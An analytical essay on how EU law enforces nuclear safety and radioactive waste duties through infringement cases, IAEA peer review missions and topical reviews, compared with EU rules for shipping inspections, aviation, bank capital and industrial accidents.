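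No country had a working civil repository for spent fuel when the Commission reported in 2024. At the end of 2019 the EU had about 54,700 tonnes of spent fuel in storage, 12 per cent more than in 2013. Disposal of less dangerous material was further along. Two thirds of all radioactive waste by volume was already in disposal sites, and the Commission considered that states were managing the rest safely. The delays have not caused a safety problem so far, but they pass the work and some of the cost to later generations, which the directive was meant to prevent.

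Finland, France and Sweden have made the most progress towards deep repositories. None of them received a letter in the two rounds of 2018, and none is among the 18 states with open cases over their programmes. All three began their projects before 2011, so the directive cannot explain their lead. The states under legal pressure have mostly produced plans.

Larger fines might not change this. The penalty in the Campania case, €120,000 a day, comes to about €44 million a year. Member states estimate that managing their radioactive waste will cost around €300 billion in total. A government facing local protests against a repository might prefer to pay a penalty of that size for some years, particularly if the alternative is losing an election. Enforcement works best where a government can comply by signing a document, whereas a repository requires decades of funding and local consent.

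The Commission is now reconsidering the directive and opened a public consultation in 2026 on how it had performed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU scrutinises nuclear waste laws as nations fall short on safe management* (2026). Joint Project's *Nuclear Waste Directive shall be amended* (2026) describes a submission, supported by twelve non-governmental organisations, that called for changes in areas including financing, public participation and long-term interim storage. The evaluation may lead to more precise duties, which would make cases easier to win but would not help member states find a site.

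### Temelín and quarrels between neighbours

The Commission brings nearly all infringement cases, but one member state can also sue another. Under Article 259 it must first take its complaint to the Commission, which has three months to give an opinion. A neighbour might have wanted this power in the dispute over the Czech plant at Temelín, for example.

Austria had no European safety law to invoke when it objected to the plant around 2000, but it had a strong bargaining position because the Czech Republic wanted to join the EU and every existing member had to agree. The Freedom Party, then part of Austria's government, wanted to use Austria's veto. The two governments negotiated at Melk in Austria in December 2000 and reached their agreement the following year. Experts from both countries then worked through Austria's technical concerns at a series of meetings, but the plant started up despite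 Austria's objections.

This settlement depended more on timing than on any principle of nuclear safety. Austria could not have put the same pressure on Germany, which was already a member, and it lost its veto over the Czech Republic when that country joined in 2004. The settlement did let the two sides discuss engineering in detail, which a court would have found difficult.

The province of Upper Austria, which owned farmland about 60 kilometres from Temelín, also asked an Austrian court for an injunction against ČEZ, the plant's operator. In October 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not give plants licensed at home better protection from such claims than plants licensed in another member state. Courts in neighbouring countries therefore cannot simply disregard a Czech licence, so the quality of Czech regulation, and any European control over it, matters more to people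 in Austria.

The 2009 directive gave Austria a legal standard for judging the institutions behind that licence, and a safety objective for the plant itself has applied since 2014. The existing Temelín reactors need only "reasonably practicable" improvements, so the objective would help Austria mainly against a new reactor on the same site. Even then, Austria would have to prove that the design or the regulator's decision fell short of a standard with no numerical limits.

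Austria has preferred to sue on other grounds. It challenged the Commission's approval of British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, and lost in 2020. A subsidy case challenges a decision the Commission has published, so a government can attack the reasoning without first gathering evidence about a foreign reactor. On plant safety, Austria still depends mainly on information from its neighbours and technical discussions with them. The directive has made those exchanges more regular and given them a legal background, but lawsuits have not replaced them.

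## What compulsory peer review has found and changed

The Commission has no reactor safety inspectors, so European law relies on experts from other countries to find out whether a regulator works well. The directive requires closer peer review than the CNS, which relies on written reports.

Article 8e of the amended directive, in the Council of the European Union's consolidated text, requires each member state to assess its own regulator and national framework at least every ten years, and then invite an international review of them. At least every six years, the states must also hold a topical peer review, in which they examine one technical subject together across their nuclear installations. After an accident that calls for measures to protect the public, the country concerned must invite an international review without undue delay. No country had needed to do this by 2022.

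After a topical review, states must take "appropriate follow-up measures" on the relevant findings and publish reports on the review. After the ten-yearly review, they only have to report the outcome to the Commission and the other member states.

### From self-assessment to follow-up visit

Article 8e does not specify who should carry out the ten-yearly review. The regulators in ENSREG unanimously recommended the IAEA's IRRS missions. According to the European Commission, these involve a self-assessment, a review mission and a follow-up mission. The Commission helps pay for them and contributed €1.8 million between 2011 and 2015.

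Suppose a country's regulator has too few people to inspect its waste stores. The country first compares its own arrangements with the IAEA safety standards, and its officials may notice the shortage themselves. An IAEA-led team then visits and checks the arrangements against 36 overarching requirements from the standards. The team makes a recommendation where the country does not comply with a requirement, and the shortage of inspectors would probably lead to one. It makes a suggestion where it sees room for improvement, and records a good practice where the country does something better than the reviewers have seen elsewhere. A follow-up team should return within four years to see what the country has done. By 2022, all but three member states had kept to that interval.

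The IAEA standards are advisory, so the Commission cannot sue a government merely for ignoring a recommendation, even if a mission calls this "non-compliance". But a shortage of staff that a mission reports might also breach the directive, and the report would then give the Commission evidence that it could not have collected itself.

If the reports were used in this way, a government that feared a lawsuit could leave out the weakest part of its system, since each state chooses which parts the team examines. The first missions to Finland and Greece, in 2012, already had a reduced scope, for whatever reason. In 2015 the European Commission urged states to choose full-scope missions.

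### What the missions found

The European Commission reported in 2022 that every member state had hosted a first mission by March of that year. The pandemic had delayed the last two, to Denmark and Portugal, from 2020, and Portugal's took place after the ten-year deadline of July 2021.

The deadline seems to have mattered most to countries with little to regulate. By the end of 2015, 19 of the 28 member states, including all those with working nuclear power plants, had hosted a mission or were about to. Five of the other nine already had one planned. Countries without nuclear power plants are also the ones that tend to miss the CNS review meetings, so getting all of them to take part was an achievement, though the Commission's financial support probably helped.

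The Commission analysed 28 missions carried out between 2015 and 2019. The teams made 686 observations: 405 recommendations, 243 suggestions and 38 good practices. The largest group of recommendations, 98, concerned regulations and guides. Another 81 concerned the government's responsibilities, 44 concerned the regulator's responsibilities and functions, and only eight concerned enforcement.

These findings are less flattering than governments' own reports, in which no government admitted to an inadequate budget. Staffing and competence at the regulator were among the subjects the visiting teams commented on most often. Many of the 405 gaps may have been minor, but they were recorded only after outsiders looked for them.

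The totals are much less informative about reactors. Going by the Commission's dates, about half of the 28 missions were follow-up visits. Of the countries that received a first mission in those years, only Germany, Hungary, Spain and the United Kingdom had working nuclear power plants. Many of the recommendations probably concerned radioactive sources in hospitals and industry, waste, or preparations for accidents abroad. A team that examines more subjects will also usually find more to criticise, and the IAEA warns in every mission report that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of a country's system and should not be used to compare countries.

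### What a closed recommendation shows

Follow-up missions in the same period closed about 86 per cent of the recommendations and suggestions from first missions. The visiting team closes an item if it is satisfied with the country's response. It can also close one on the basis of progress so far, if it is confident that the country will finish the work. In the earlier example, the team might close the recommendation after the government had approved and funded the twenty new posts but before all the inspectors had started work.

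The figure is good evidence that governments act on most of the advice they receive, but the Commission cites it as proof that peer review makes nuclear power safer. A finding can be closed even if the new inspectors find no faults that their predecessors missed, or if a later finance minister cuts their posts. The figure also counts suggestions together with recommendations, so a revised handbook counts as much as a new law.

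The findings that remain open may be the most important. In its response to the 2024 follow-up mission, the UK government acknowledged that some recommendations from 2019 were still open. Three recommendations concerned the resources of the bodies that regulate radiological safety. The government promised to report its progress at the next mission, the date of which had yet to be agreed. By 2024 the United Kingdom had left Euratom, so the directive no longer applied to it, but even if it had, it would not have obliged the government to follow the recommendations.

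In 2022, seven years after its first reminder, the European Commission noted that some governments still did not send it the outcome of their missions, as they are required to do. This does little practical harm, because the IAEA publishes every mission report on its website. But reporting takes only a single email, and the Commission can easily prove a breach, so the lapse suggests that neither side treats the procedure as strict law.

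### Two topical reviews

Topical reviews deal more directly with the plants than IRRS missions, which examine regulators and legislation. Their procedure follows that of the post-Fukushima stress tests, starting with the operators' own assessments and ending with a national action plan.

The first review dealt with ageing, because radiation makes steel brittle, cable insulation deteriorates and buried pipes corrode. It focused on reactor pressure vessels, electrical cables, concealed pipework and concrete containment buildings. The German environment ministry's fact sheet *Erstes themenbezogenes Peer Review (TPR)* gives the number of reactors covered. The second review dealt with fire, which can disable several safety systems at once and which the European reviews after Fukushima had not covered. ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025) describes the results of the second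 review, and ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews* outlines both.

| | Ageing, 2017–2018 | Fire protection, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 16 member states, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine | 18 member states, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Installations | 153 power reactors and 16 research reactors | 122 selected installations of all kinds |
| Written questions | More than 2,300 | 2,691 |
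| Overall verdict | No major deficiencies in how countries manage ageing at power plants | No critical deficiencies |
| National action plans | Due September 2019 | Due 2025–2026 |

The reviewers found that every country had a programme for managing ageing at its power plants. They saw more room for improvement at research reactors and in certain components. Countries committed, for example, to inspecting concealed pipework more closely and ensuring that cables would still work in an extreme accident.

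The fire review recorded 95 findings about individual countries: 39 areas of good performance and 56 areas for improvement. ENSREG's web page gives slightly lower totals, 38 and 54. The countries had identified 43 of the 56 areas for improvement in their own assessments, and their peers added the other 13. The peers also influenced the self-assessments, because operators and regulators did them in preparation for the review and knew that 42 foreign experts would read the results.

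The same figures are relevant to the argument that openness makes governments less candid. Unlike the parties to the CNS, ENSREG published the questions and answers and a report on each country, and outsiders could take part. Joint Project (2025), a network concerned with nuclear risk, commissioned the nuclear expert Oda Becker to send in questions and analyse the replies. Countries still admitted most of the listed weaknesses themselves, so publicity evidently did not keep them silent. However, they may have admitted only the weaknesses that were easy to fix, and no fine depends directly on a finding.

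National regulators also chose the 122 installations that were reviewed, on the understanding that lessons from these would apply to similar ones left out. The board that ran the review checked the selections and advised some countries to add installations or justify their choices better. ENSREG treated this advice as non-binding, and each country made the final decision. A finding of "no critical deficiencies" is therefore a judgement about the chosen sites, based mainly on documents. Reviewers did visit some research reactors, after the European Commission (2018) had listed country visits as a possible improvement on the first review.

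Some interesting technical observations led to no general finding. An earthquake can start fires in several parts of a plant at once, but the reviewers noted that safety analyses generally assume a single fire. They also found that estimates of fire's contribution to the risk of core damage varied greatly, even between reactors of similar technology, and that the national reports did not contain enough information to explain why. ENSREG suggested studying this further. The three challenges it named for Europe as a whole were a shared record of fires at all types of installation, guidance for turning broad objectives into detailed analyses, and new sources of ignition such as lithium-ion batteries.

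It is difficult to tell how much of the resulting work is complete. The European Commission reported that all the member states concerned had sent an update or a final report for the ageing review by 2021, but it did not say how many actions were finished. Progress is easier to follow in individual countries. France's nuclear regulator, ASNR (2021), published the country's closure report in June 2021, and the British regulator, ONR, reported on its own actions a month later in *ENSREG Topical Peer Review on Ageing Management* (2021). ENSREG's *TPR I National Action Plans* carries a disclaimer that the plans belong to the member states, which also decide when an action is finished.

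The work on fire protection has only begun. ENSREG's *EU-level reports TPR II* announced the action plans for 2025 and 2026. The British plan (ONR, 2026) lists some actions as complete and others as in progress. ENSREG is already discussing the subject of a third review, to run from 2027 to 2031. The board of the fire review warned that the exercise had strained the supply of expert reviewers. Continuing to add subjects could therefore leave regulators with less time to check whether operators have dealt with the previous ones.

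### The technical standards that the directive lacks

Reviewers need a shared idea of good fire protection to compare it across 22 countries. The directive does not provide one, but the reference levels of WENRA, the Western European regulators' association, largely do.

One of WENRA's common requirements is that operators analyse experience from their own plants and elsewhere, and continuously use it to improve safety. Another is that designers consider credible combinations of events, such as an earthquake followed by a fire. Neither requirement contains a number, but a regulator can check whether the analysis exists. WENRA has separate reference levels for research reactors and waste stores.

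WENRA has no authority over governments or operators, so a reference level binds an operator only when the national regulator writes it into a rule or a licence. The topical reviews give regulators a recurring reason to do so. Under the preamble to the 2014 amendment, the subject of a review should come from the reference levels, or from accidents, operating experience or new technology. WENRA proposed fire protection, then wrote the specification that every national report had to follow. In it, WENRA quoted the relevant levels and asked each country how it used them.

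The answers suggest wide but uneven adoption. ENSREG names 17 countries that have nuclear fire rules in addition to ordinary fire regulations. Most of them reported putting WENRA's levels for power plants into their regulations or guidance, but guidance does not always bind an operator. In Romania, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine, the nuclear fire rules covered only power plants, and Romania was revising its rules to include other installations. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland relied on the fire regulations that apply to any industrial building. The Netherlands, the only one of the four with a working nuclear power plant, added nuclear requirements through the licence.

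Adoption appears less widespread in the safety reviews that individual plants undergo every ten years. Only a few member states told the European Commission that operators had to follow a method based on the reference levels and an IAEA guide. Neither ENSREG nor the Commission counted how many levels each country had adopted, and both relied on countries' own reports.

The directive is only partly responsible for this harmonisation, which WENRA's members began voluntarily before the directive existed. The 17 countries with special nuclear fire rules include Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which the directive does not bind. The directive probably contributed by keeping regulators returning to the subject after the first wave of harmonisation.

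### Whether plants became safer

The directive clearly increased the amount of reviewing. Several of the governments it covers had invited IAEA missions voluntarily before 2009, and all of them have invited missions since. Regulators and experts have exchanged about 5,000 written questions in two topical reviews. These figures measure effort, which does not always produce results.

There is moderate evidence that reviews changed how countries regulate. Governments closed most of the IRRS findings, and some that reorganised their regulators cited IRRS recommendations as a reason. A specific recommendation followed by a specific reform is better evidence than a general rise in standards, because it suggests how the review led to the reform. But governments sometimes want outside support for a reform they have already planned, and in those cases the mission may have affected the reform's timing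 more than its content.

Whether better regulation has led to safer equipment is poorly documented. Equipment improvements should come mainly from the operators' ten-yearly safety reviews, which all member states with nuclear installations require. Some states gave the European Commission examples of the results, such as stronger reactor buildings to withstand earthquakes, additional cooling and better fire protection in France. But the Commission found that states provided few details on how effective the reviews were, or on how operators used the directive's safety objective to identify improvements. French operators might have made the same changes without the directive.

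Accident statistics cannot show whether the directive has made plants safer, because severe accidents are too rare. If, purely for illustration, Europe had 130 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year, it could expect one such accident about every 77 years and would have about an 82 per cent chance of going 15 years without one. If the directive had halved the risk at every plant, that chance would rise to about 91 per cent. The absence of a severe accident since 2011 is therefore likely either way. The same applies to ENSREG's observation that no fire in the EU in recent decades has defeated every layer of protection.

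Researchers could instead study more frequent events, such as failures of safety equipment and fires that operators put out, or measure the time between the discovery of a weakness and its repair. But a regulator that becomes stricter may receive more incident reports, which would make its plants look less safe. Operators' calculations of the risk of core damage are available for many plants, but the unexplained differences in the fire estimates show that the calculations would be hard to compare between countries.

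A convincing study would also need a comparison group, because safety might have improved everywhere after Fukushima. The obvious candidates are parties to the CNS outside the EU, which have the same treaty duties but no European court. Neither the Commission's 2022 review nor ENSREG's fire report makes this comparison. The countries most like EU members would make a poor control group, because they have joined the EU's peer reviews voluntarily. Switzerland and Ukraine took part in the stress tests and both topical reviews, and the United Kingdom chose to join the fire review after leaving the EU (ONR, *Second Topical Peer Review on fire safety published*, 2023). If plants in these countries improved as much as plants in the EU, the legal duty might have made no difference, or voluntary peer review might have worked as well as compulsory review.

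A researcher would struggle to isolate the directive's effect by comparing Europe with countries that stayed outside the European reviews, such as the United States and Japan. The legal contrast would be clearer, but those countries also differ from Europe in many other ways, including their electricity markets and their response to Fukushima.

Britain and Switzerland took part voluntarily, which suggests that regulators find the reviews useful. It also weakens the case that compulsion was necessary for countries with established nuclear industries. The legal duty is more valuable in case a government would prefer not to invite reviewers, perhaps because it has cut its regulator's budget. No member state had refused outright by 2022, so the duty has not been tested against one that did.

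Comparisons within Europe may be more promising. Member states hosted their first missions at different times between 2011 and 2022, so a researcher could check whether regulators that had hosted one increased their staff or inspections more than regulators still waiting. A researcher could also use the topical reviews to compare progress on ageing after 2018 with progress on fire protection, which nobody had yet reviewed. Both studies would need consistent records for each regulator and plant over many years, which the reviews were not designed to produce. The directive's preamble even advises against using the topical reports to rank the safety of installations. That advice probably makes regulators more willing to take part, but it also makes the effect of their work harder to measure.

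## The same conversion in shipping, aviation, banking and industrial safety

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to show whether Europe's nuclear directive has made nuclear plants safer. Other fields may offer better evidence, because inspectors find faulty ships every day and chemical plants have serious accidents every year. The EU has binding safety law for shipping, aviation, banking and chemical plants, each alongside an international arrangement with weaker enforcement. The results differ widely, and in chemical safety the European law came before the international arrangement.

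### Inspecting foreign ships in port

A ship's flag state, the country where its owner registers it, is responsible for certifying it. Treaties such as SOLAS, the convention on safety of life at sea, specify what flag states must check, including the hull and fire doors. No outside body can punish a flag state that certifies unsafe ships. Flag states also have a commercial reason to be lenient, since they earn fees from owners who can move their ships to another register.

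Port inspection avoids this problem. A foreign ship in a French harbour is under French jurisdiction, so a French inspector can board it and check its condition against the treaties. The inspector can order repairs if the fire doors do not close, and can detain a dangerous ship until the owner has fixed the faults that make it dangerous.

In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries agreed to carry out such inspections systematically. The agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, is not a treaty and created no legal duties. Each authority undertook to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, and they shared the results so that inspectors in Hamburg did not repeat an inspection just done in Rotterdam. An authority that did less than its share could undermine the scheme, because owners of substandard ships could send them to its ports.

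A 1995 directive made the inspections, including the 25 per cent minimum, compulsory for EU member states. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled against France for inspecting too few ships. The judges only had to compare the share of ships France had inspected with the required minimum, which is far easier than deciding whether a nuclear regulator has enough staff.

The current directive, from 2009, replaced the quota with a system based on risk. Since 2011 a high-risk ship has been due for inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship can go up to three years without one. Members of the memorandum outside the EU, such as Canada and the United Kingdom, use the same system but are not subject to the EU court.

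The EU left the technical standards to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The EU's directive lists the conventions that inspectors must enforce, and national authorities employ the inspectors. The European Maritime Safety Agency runs the shared database and visits countries to check how they apply the rules, but does not detain ships itself.

When the international rules change, EU legislators have to update the list. The 2009 directive did not cover the conventions on ballast water and wreck removal, which member states had ratified since 2011. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)271* (2023) describes the proposal to add both and create a quicker way to add others. The resulting amendment took effect in January 2025, but member states have until July 2027 to transpose it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024). The European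 Parliament's *Port State control* (2024) describes it as one of four maritime safety laws passed together to bring EU legislation into line with the revised international rules.

The inspections produce far more data than anything in nuclear safety. In 2025 inspectors under the Paris Memorandum carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, or 60 per cent, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. They detained ships 688 times and banned 19 from the region's ports. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that fire safety accounted for 16.8 per cent of the deficiencies, and fire doors alone for 3.1 per cent.

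According to the Paris MoU (2025), the detention rate was 4.25 per cent in 2022, 3.81 per cent in 2023 and 4.03 per cent in 2024. It rose to 4.18 per cent in 2025. The increase since 2023 could mean that ships are getting worse, that inspectors are getting stricter, or that the risk system is getting better at identifying bad ships. The rate also does not measure the condition of all ships visiting Europe, because inspectors choose riskier ships.

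Inspection results also have consequences for flag states under the Paris MoU, and the CNS has no comparable mechanism. The MoU places every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list, according to how often inspectors detained its ships. Ships with a poorly performing flag face more frequent inspections, which gives careful owners a reason to register elsewhere.

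It is harder to show that the inspections prevent accidents. The strongest claim comes from the Tokyo Memorandum, a similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific region. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats the Memorandum's argument that a falling casualty rate, strongly correlated with the detention rate, proves that the inspections work. But both rates would also fall if owners replaced old ships for commercial reasons. A better test would compare later accidents among similar inspected and uninspected ships, accounting for inspectors' tendency to pick the ships they most distrust.

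The Tokyo Memorandum is a more useful comparison, because it has no directive or regional court behind it. Its members carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in its history, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Maritime authorities can evidently carry out many inspections without a legal duty to do so. The directive probably does more to stop individual governments from falling behind, as France had, than to raise the total number of inspections.

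### From joint aviation codes to a European agency

In 1944, governments signed the Chicago Convention, a global aviation treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO sets minimum standards, but a government that cannot or will not meet one may notify ICAO of a "difference" and keep its own rule. European countries wanted more uniform rules, partly because several of them were building Airbus aircraft together.

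European national aviation authorities cooperated through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which wrote common codes called Joint Aviation Requirements. In Cyprus in 1990, the authorities agreed to develop, accept and apply these codes. But the JAA was an association of national bodies and could only recommend a code, which had no legal force in a country until that country put it into national law.

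Many countries did not adopt all of the JAA's codes. Shortly before a European agency took over in 2003, Learmount reported in Flight International the results of what he called a name-and-shame exercise by the JAA. The codes fell into seven groups, covering airworthiness, maintenance, licensing and operations. Only the United Kingdom had adopted all seven. France and Germany lacked one, Italy two and Spain three, while Greece, Portugal and Turkey had adopted only part of the maintenance codes.

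The JAA's secretary general, Klaus Koplin, said that "99%" were using the codes in practice. If so, the gap in actual safety was much smaller than the gap in law. But he also thought the lack of enforcement was bad for safety and standardisation. An authority that applies a code by custom may have no legal power over an airline that refuses to follow it. Learmount reported that the bureaucratic and legal difficulty of adopting the codes had discouraged many of the countries that lagged behind. To that extent, the delays fit the Chayes theory that failures to comply seldom come from defiance.

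Manufacturers also complained that they could not get a single approval for an aircraft design. Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, explains that the JAA could not issue certificates on behalf of its members. The JAA also covered matters such as crews' working hours, which affect airlines' costs as well as safety. After the EU opened a single aviation market in the 1990s, an airline whose government allowed longer hours could undercut its competitors. FlightGlobal blamed the JAA's problems largely on its creation as a "loose association" instead of a legal entity.

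Governments first tried to replace the JAA by treaty with a new international organisation whose rules would apply directly in each country. Some member states, including Ireland and Italy, argued that this would require constitutional changes and perhaps referendums. EU case law was another obstacle, because it probably allowed the EU to give an outside body power over individual decisions but not over general rules. Britain still preferred a treaty because it feared losing more power to Brussels, while Germany favoured a body within the EU.

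Governments abandoned the treaty, and in 2002 the EU passed *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* instead. The EU set up the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) through this regulation, reasoning that a single expert body should take over tasks then divided between the European and national levels. The regulation applied directly in member states, so a Greek or Portuguese parliament no longer had to adopt each code in the fields it covered. Flight International reported that countries outside the EU still had to put the codes into national law.

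The transfer was gradual. When EASA began work in September 2003, it dealt only with the design, airworthiness and maintenance of aircraft. Airline operations and pilots' licences stayed with the old system for some years. The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) wrote that creating the new authority "has not been smooth".

EASA is much more powerful than any European nuclear body. It certifies aircraft designs on behalf of all the member states, which have notified ICAO that EASA represents them in this task. It can also order checks or repairs on every aircraft of a given type. It can ground them all, as it did with the Dassault Falcon 7X business jet in 2011 after an incident, whereas no European authority can shut down every reactor of one design.

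EASA drafts binding rules for the Commission to take forward, and adopts only the more detailed technical specifications itself, because a Court of Justice doctrine from the 1950s prevents EU institutions from delegating broad policy choices to an agency. The specifications are formally advisory, but Ratajczyk points out that they become binding in an individual case once EASA notifies a manufacturer that it will judge a new design against them. This arrangement keeps political choices with legislators and lets engineers update the detail quickly. National authorities apply most of the rules to airlines, pilots and airports.

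ICAO provides an outside check on those authorities through compulsory safety audits, which it has run since 1999. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing operators and correcting faults. They do not certify individual aircraft or airlines. Their work resembles an IRRS mission more than a CNS review meeting.

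ICAO cannot fine a country with poor audit results, but other governments can act on them. Under a 2005 regulation, the EU takes ICAO's findings into account when it decides which foreign airlines to ban from its airspace. A government that ignores the auditors therefore risks having its airlines banned from the EU. As with port inspection, the sanction is loss of access to a market, and creating it required no treaty amendment.

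The clearest measured result of the European conversion is legal uniformity. Before 2003 only one country had adopted every group of codes, and afterwards the same rules applied everywhere in the fields transferred to the EU. Whether the conversion reduced accidents is much more doubtful. Fatal airline accidents have become rarer in most of the world, and if Koplin was right that nearly everyone already used the codes, EASA changed the law more than it changed safety practice.

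### Bank capital: a strict standard and a weaker European law

Bank capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum levels for it. Its standards have no legal force, but they are precise. A bank weights each asset by its risk and holds capital equal to at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. For example, a €100,000 business loan with a weight of 100 per cent requires €8,000 of capital.

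Because the standard is so precise, anyone can calculate how far a law weakens it. To encourage banks to lend more to small and medium-sized businesses, EU law reduced the requirement for those loans by about 24 per cent, so the bank in the example would need only about €6,100.

The Committee also runs peer reviews that compare each member's rules with the standards. In 2014, a team led by a Canadian supervisor, with experts from six other jurisdictions, examined the EU's rules. They graded 14 components on a four-point scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant" and published the result, whereas the CNS country groups neither give grades nor publish their results.

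According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014), EU law was compliant on eight of the 14 components and largely compliant on four. It was materially non-compliant on the internal models that banks use to estimate credit risk, and it received the lowest grade on derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks should hold capital in case such a contract loses value because the other party's finances deteriorate, but EU law exempted contracts with many industrial companies, pension funds and governments.

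The team graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, although most components had passed. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* emphasised that the Committee had given no other jurisdiction such a low overall grade. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, published the same day, gave the United States two materially non-compliant grades but none at the lowest level.

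The European authorities disputed some findings. They argued that the Committee was already planning to rewrite the derivatives rule, so it made little sense to change EU law first. They also rejected the team's reading of the rules on mortgages and on banks that own insurers. On mortgages, EU law let a bank apply a low weight to the well-secured part of a loan and a higher weight to the rest, which the authorities considered compatible with the Basel text. No court has the final word on that text, so there is room for such disagreements even though the standard is very precise.

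A poor grade also did not mean that European banks were weak. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) explains that the programme does not judge how well supervisors do their work or whether banks hold enough capital. The programme also gave the EU no credit where its law was stricter than the standard. The European authorities replied that every bank in the sample remained well capitalised even after correcting for the differences.

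Another defence is that the EU applies the standards more widely than it has to. The Basel Committee writes them for large international banks, but the EU applies them to all its banks, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A rule designed for a global investment bank may not suit a small savings bank. This explains some exemptions for small borrowers and simple banks, but it is a weak justification for easing requirements on the largest banks' derivatives and trading.

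The rules on trading risk are the clearest recent example. After the 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital to cover losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade, the Basel Committee wrote a stricter method for calculating capital requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes what followed.

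| Date | Decision | Start of the binding requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Basel Committee completes the standard | January 2022, later January 2023 |
| 2019 | EU requires banks to report figures under the new method | None yet |
| 2024 | EU adopts the method as a binding requirement | January 2025 |
| July 2024 | Commission postpones it by a year | January 2026 |
| June 2025 | Commission postpones it by another year | January 2027 |
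| June 2026 | Commission adopts temporary relief to the end of 2029 | January 2027, with reduced effect |

By 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone the rules, so it softened them instead. Under the June act, a bank whose capital requirement would rise can offset the increase with a multiplier that is recalculated every three months. The act also turns a test of banks' internal models into a monitoring exercise, so failing it no longer affects the capital they must hold. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called this a delay, and the act does have much of the practical effect of one, although it did not move the legal start date. If the relief lasts its whole term, the standard will not apply in full until 2030, eight years after the date the Committee first set.

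The Commission's reason was competition. Banks can sell the same financial products from London, New York or Frankfurt, so a stricter rule in one place may move business elsewhere. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* argues that delays in other major jurisdictions would put EU banks at a disadvantage. Canada and Japan had already applied the standard, but in March 2026 the United States was still consulting on its version and had set no start date. The United Kingdom planned to apply its main method in 2027 and the rules for internal models a year later.

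This argument has some force, since losing business to New York would not make the world's banks safer. But each government can use it to justify waiting for the others. The EU's 2024 law allowed the Commission to postpone or soften the trading rules if other countries fell behind. The clause was meant to protect fair competition, but it also made the EU's timetable depend partly on US decisions.

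The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object to the June act, or six if they extended the period. Meanwhile, the Commission was planning lasting changes. In July the European Commission (2026) argued that the EU's version of the Basel standards did not always suit European banks. ECO's *Bruxelas prepara "pacote legislativo abrangente" para reforçar banca europeia* (2026) reported that in September the commissioner responsible promised a legislative package for early 2027. She also described EU banks as more resilient and better capitalised than before 2008, so the pressure for change came from concern about growth and competitiveness rather than a failure of the existing rules.

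One possible target is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can cut its capital requirement by using its own risk models. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that, of the options compared, making the EU's temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in December that the Commission would probably drop one discount from its final trading rules, while dealers were asking for a new allowance for diversified portfolios. Some relief may therefore disappear, but the Commission is negotiating over content that the Basel Committee settled in 2019.

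Making the standards enforceable in court did not protect them, because courts enforce whatever legislators enact. EU capital law, with its exemptions, binds French and Italian banks, and nobody can sue the EU for departing from Basel. The public grades of 2014 embarrassed the European authorities enough that they replied in detail, but twelve years later competition with American banks influenced the rules more than criticism from peers did.

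### Industrial accidents: European law before the treaty

On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing highly toxic dioxin. The authorities evacuated more than 600 people and treated many others. Two years earlier, an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people. In 1982, when no general treaty on major accident hazards existed, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, responded with a directive on them, usually called the Seveso Directive.

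The directive therefore built on national rules and experience rather than converting an international duty into European law. It required companies to identify their hazards, take precautions, prepare emergency plans and report major accidents. The Community tightened it after the disaster at Bhopal in India in 1984 and a warehouse fire near Basel in 1986.

The fire near Basel showed the limits of regional law. The directive did not apply to the warehouse because Switzerland was outside the Community, but water used to fight the fire washed chemicals into the Rhine that killed fish far downstream in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Countries in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose members include Switzerland and the then communist states, negotiated a wider agreement, the Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents. They adopted it in Helsinki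 in 1992, and it took effect in 2000.

The negotiators used much of the European model. The convention identifies hazardous sites by the substances they hold and the quantities, then requires prevention, emergency planning and information for the public. It adds duties between states, such as notifying and consulting a neighbour that an accident could affect. Countries report on how they apply it, but it has no inspectorate or court of its own. Countries outside the Community therefore took on similar rules without the enforcement that the Commission could provide inside it.

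European law and the treaty later influenced each other. A second Seveso Directive in 1996 took account of the new treaty, which the Community joined. A third, adopted in 2012, updated the list of substances to match a new system for classifying chemicals, and the parties to the treaty amended their own list two years later to keep the two lists consistent. European law could shape the treaty because it was already a tested model when negotiations began, and many of the governments negotiating already applied it.

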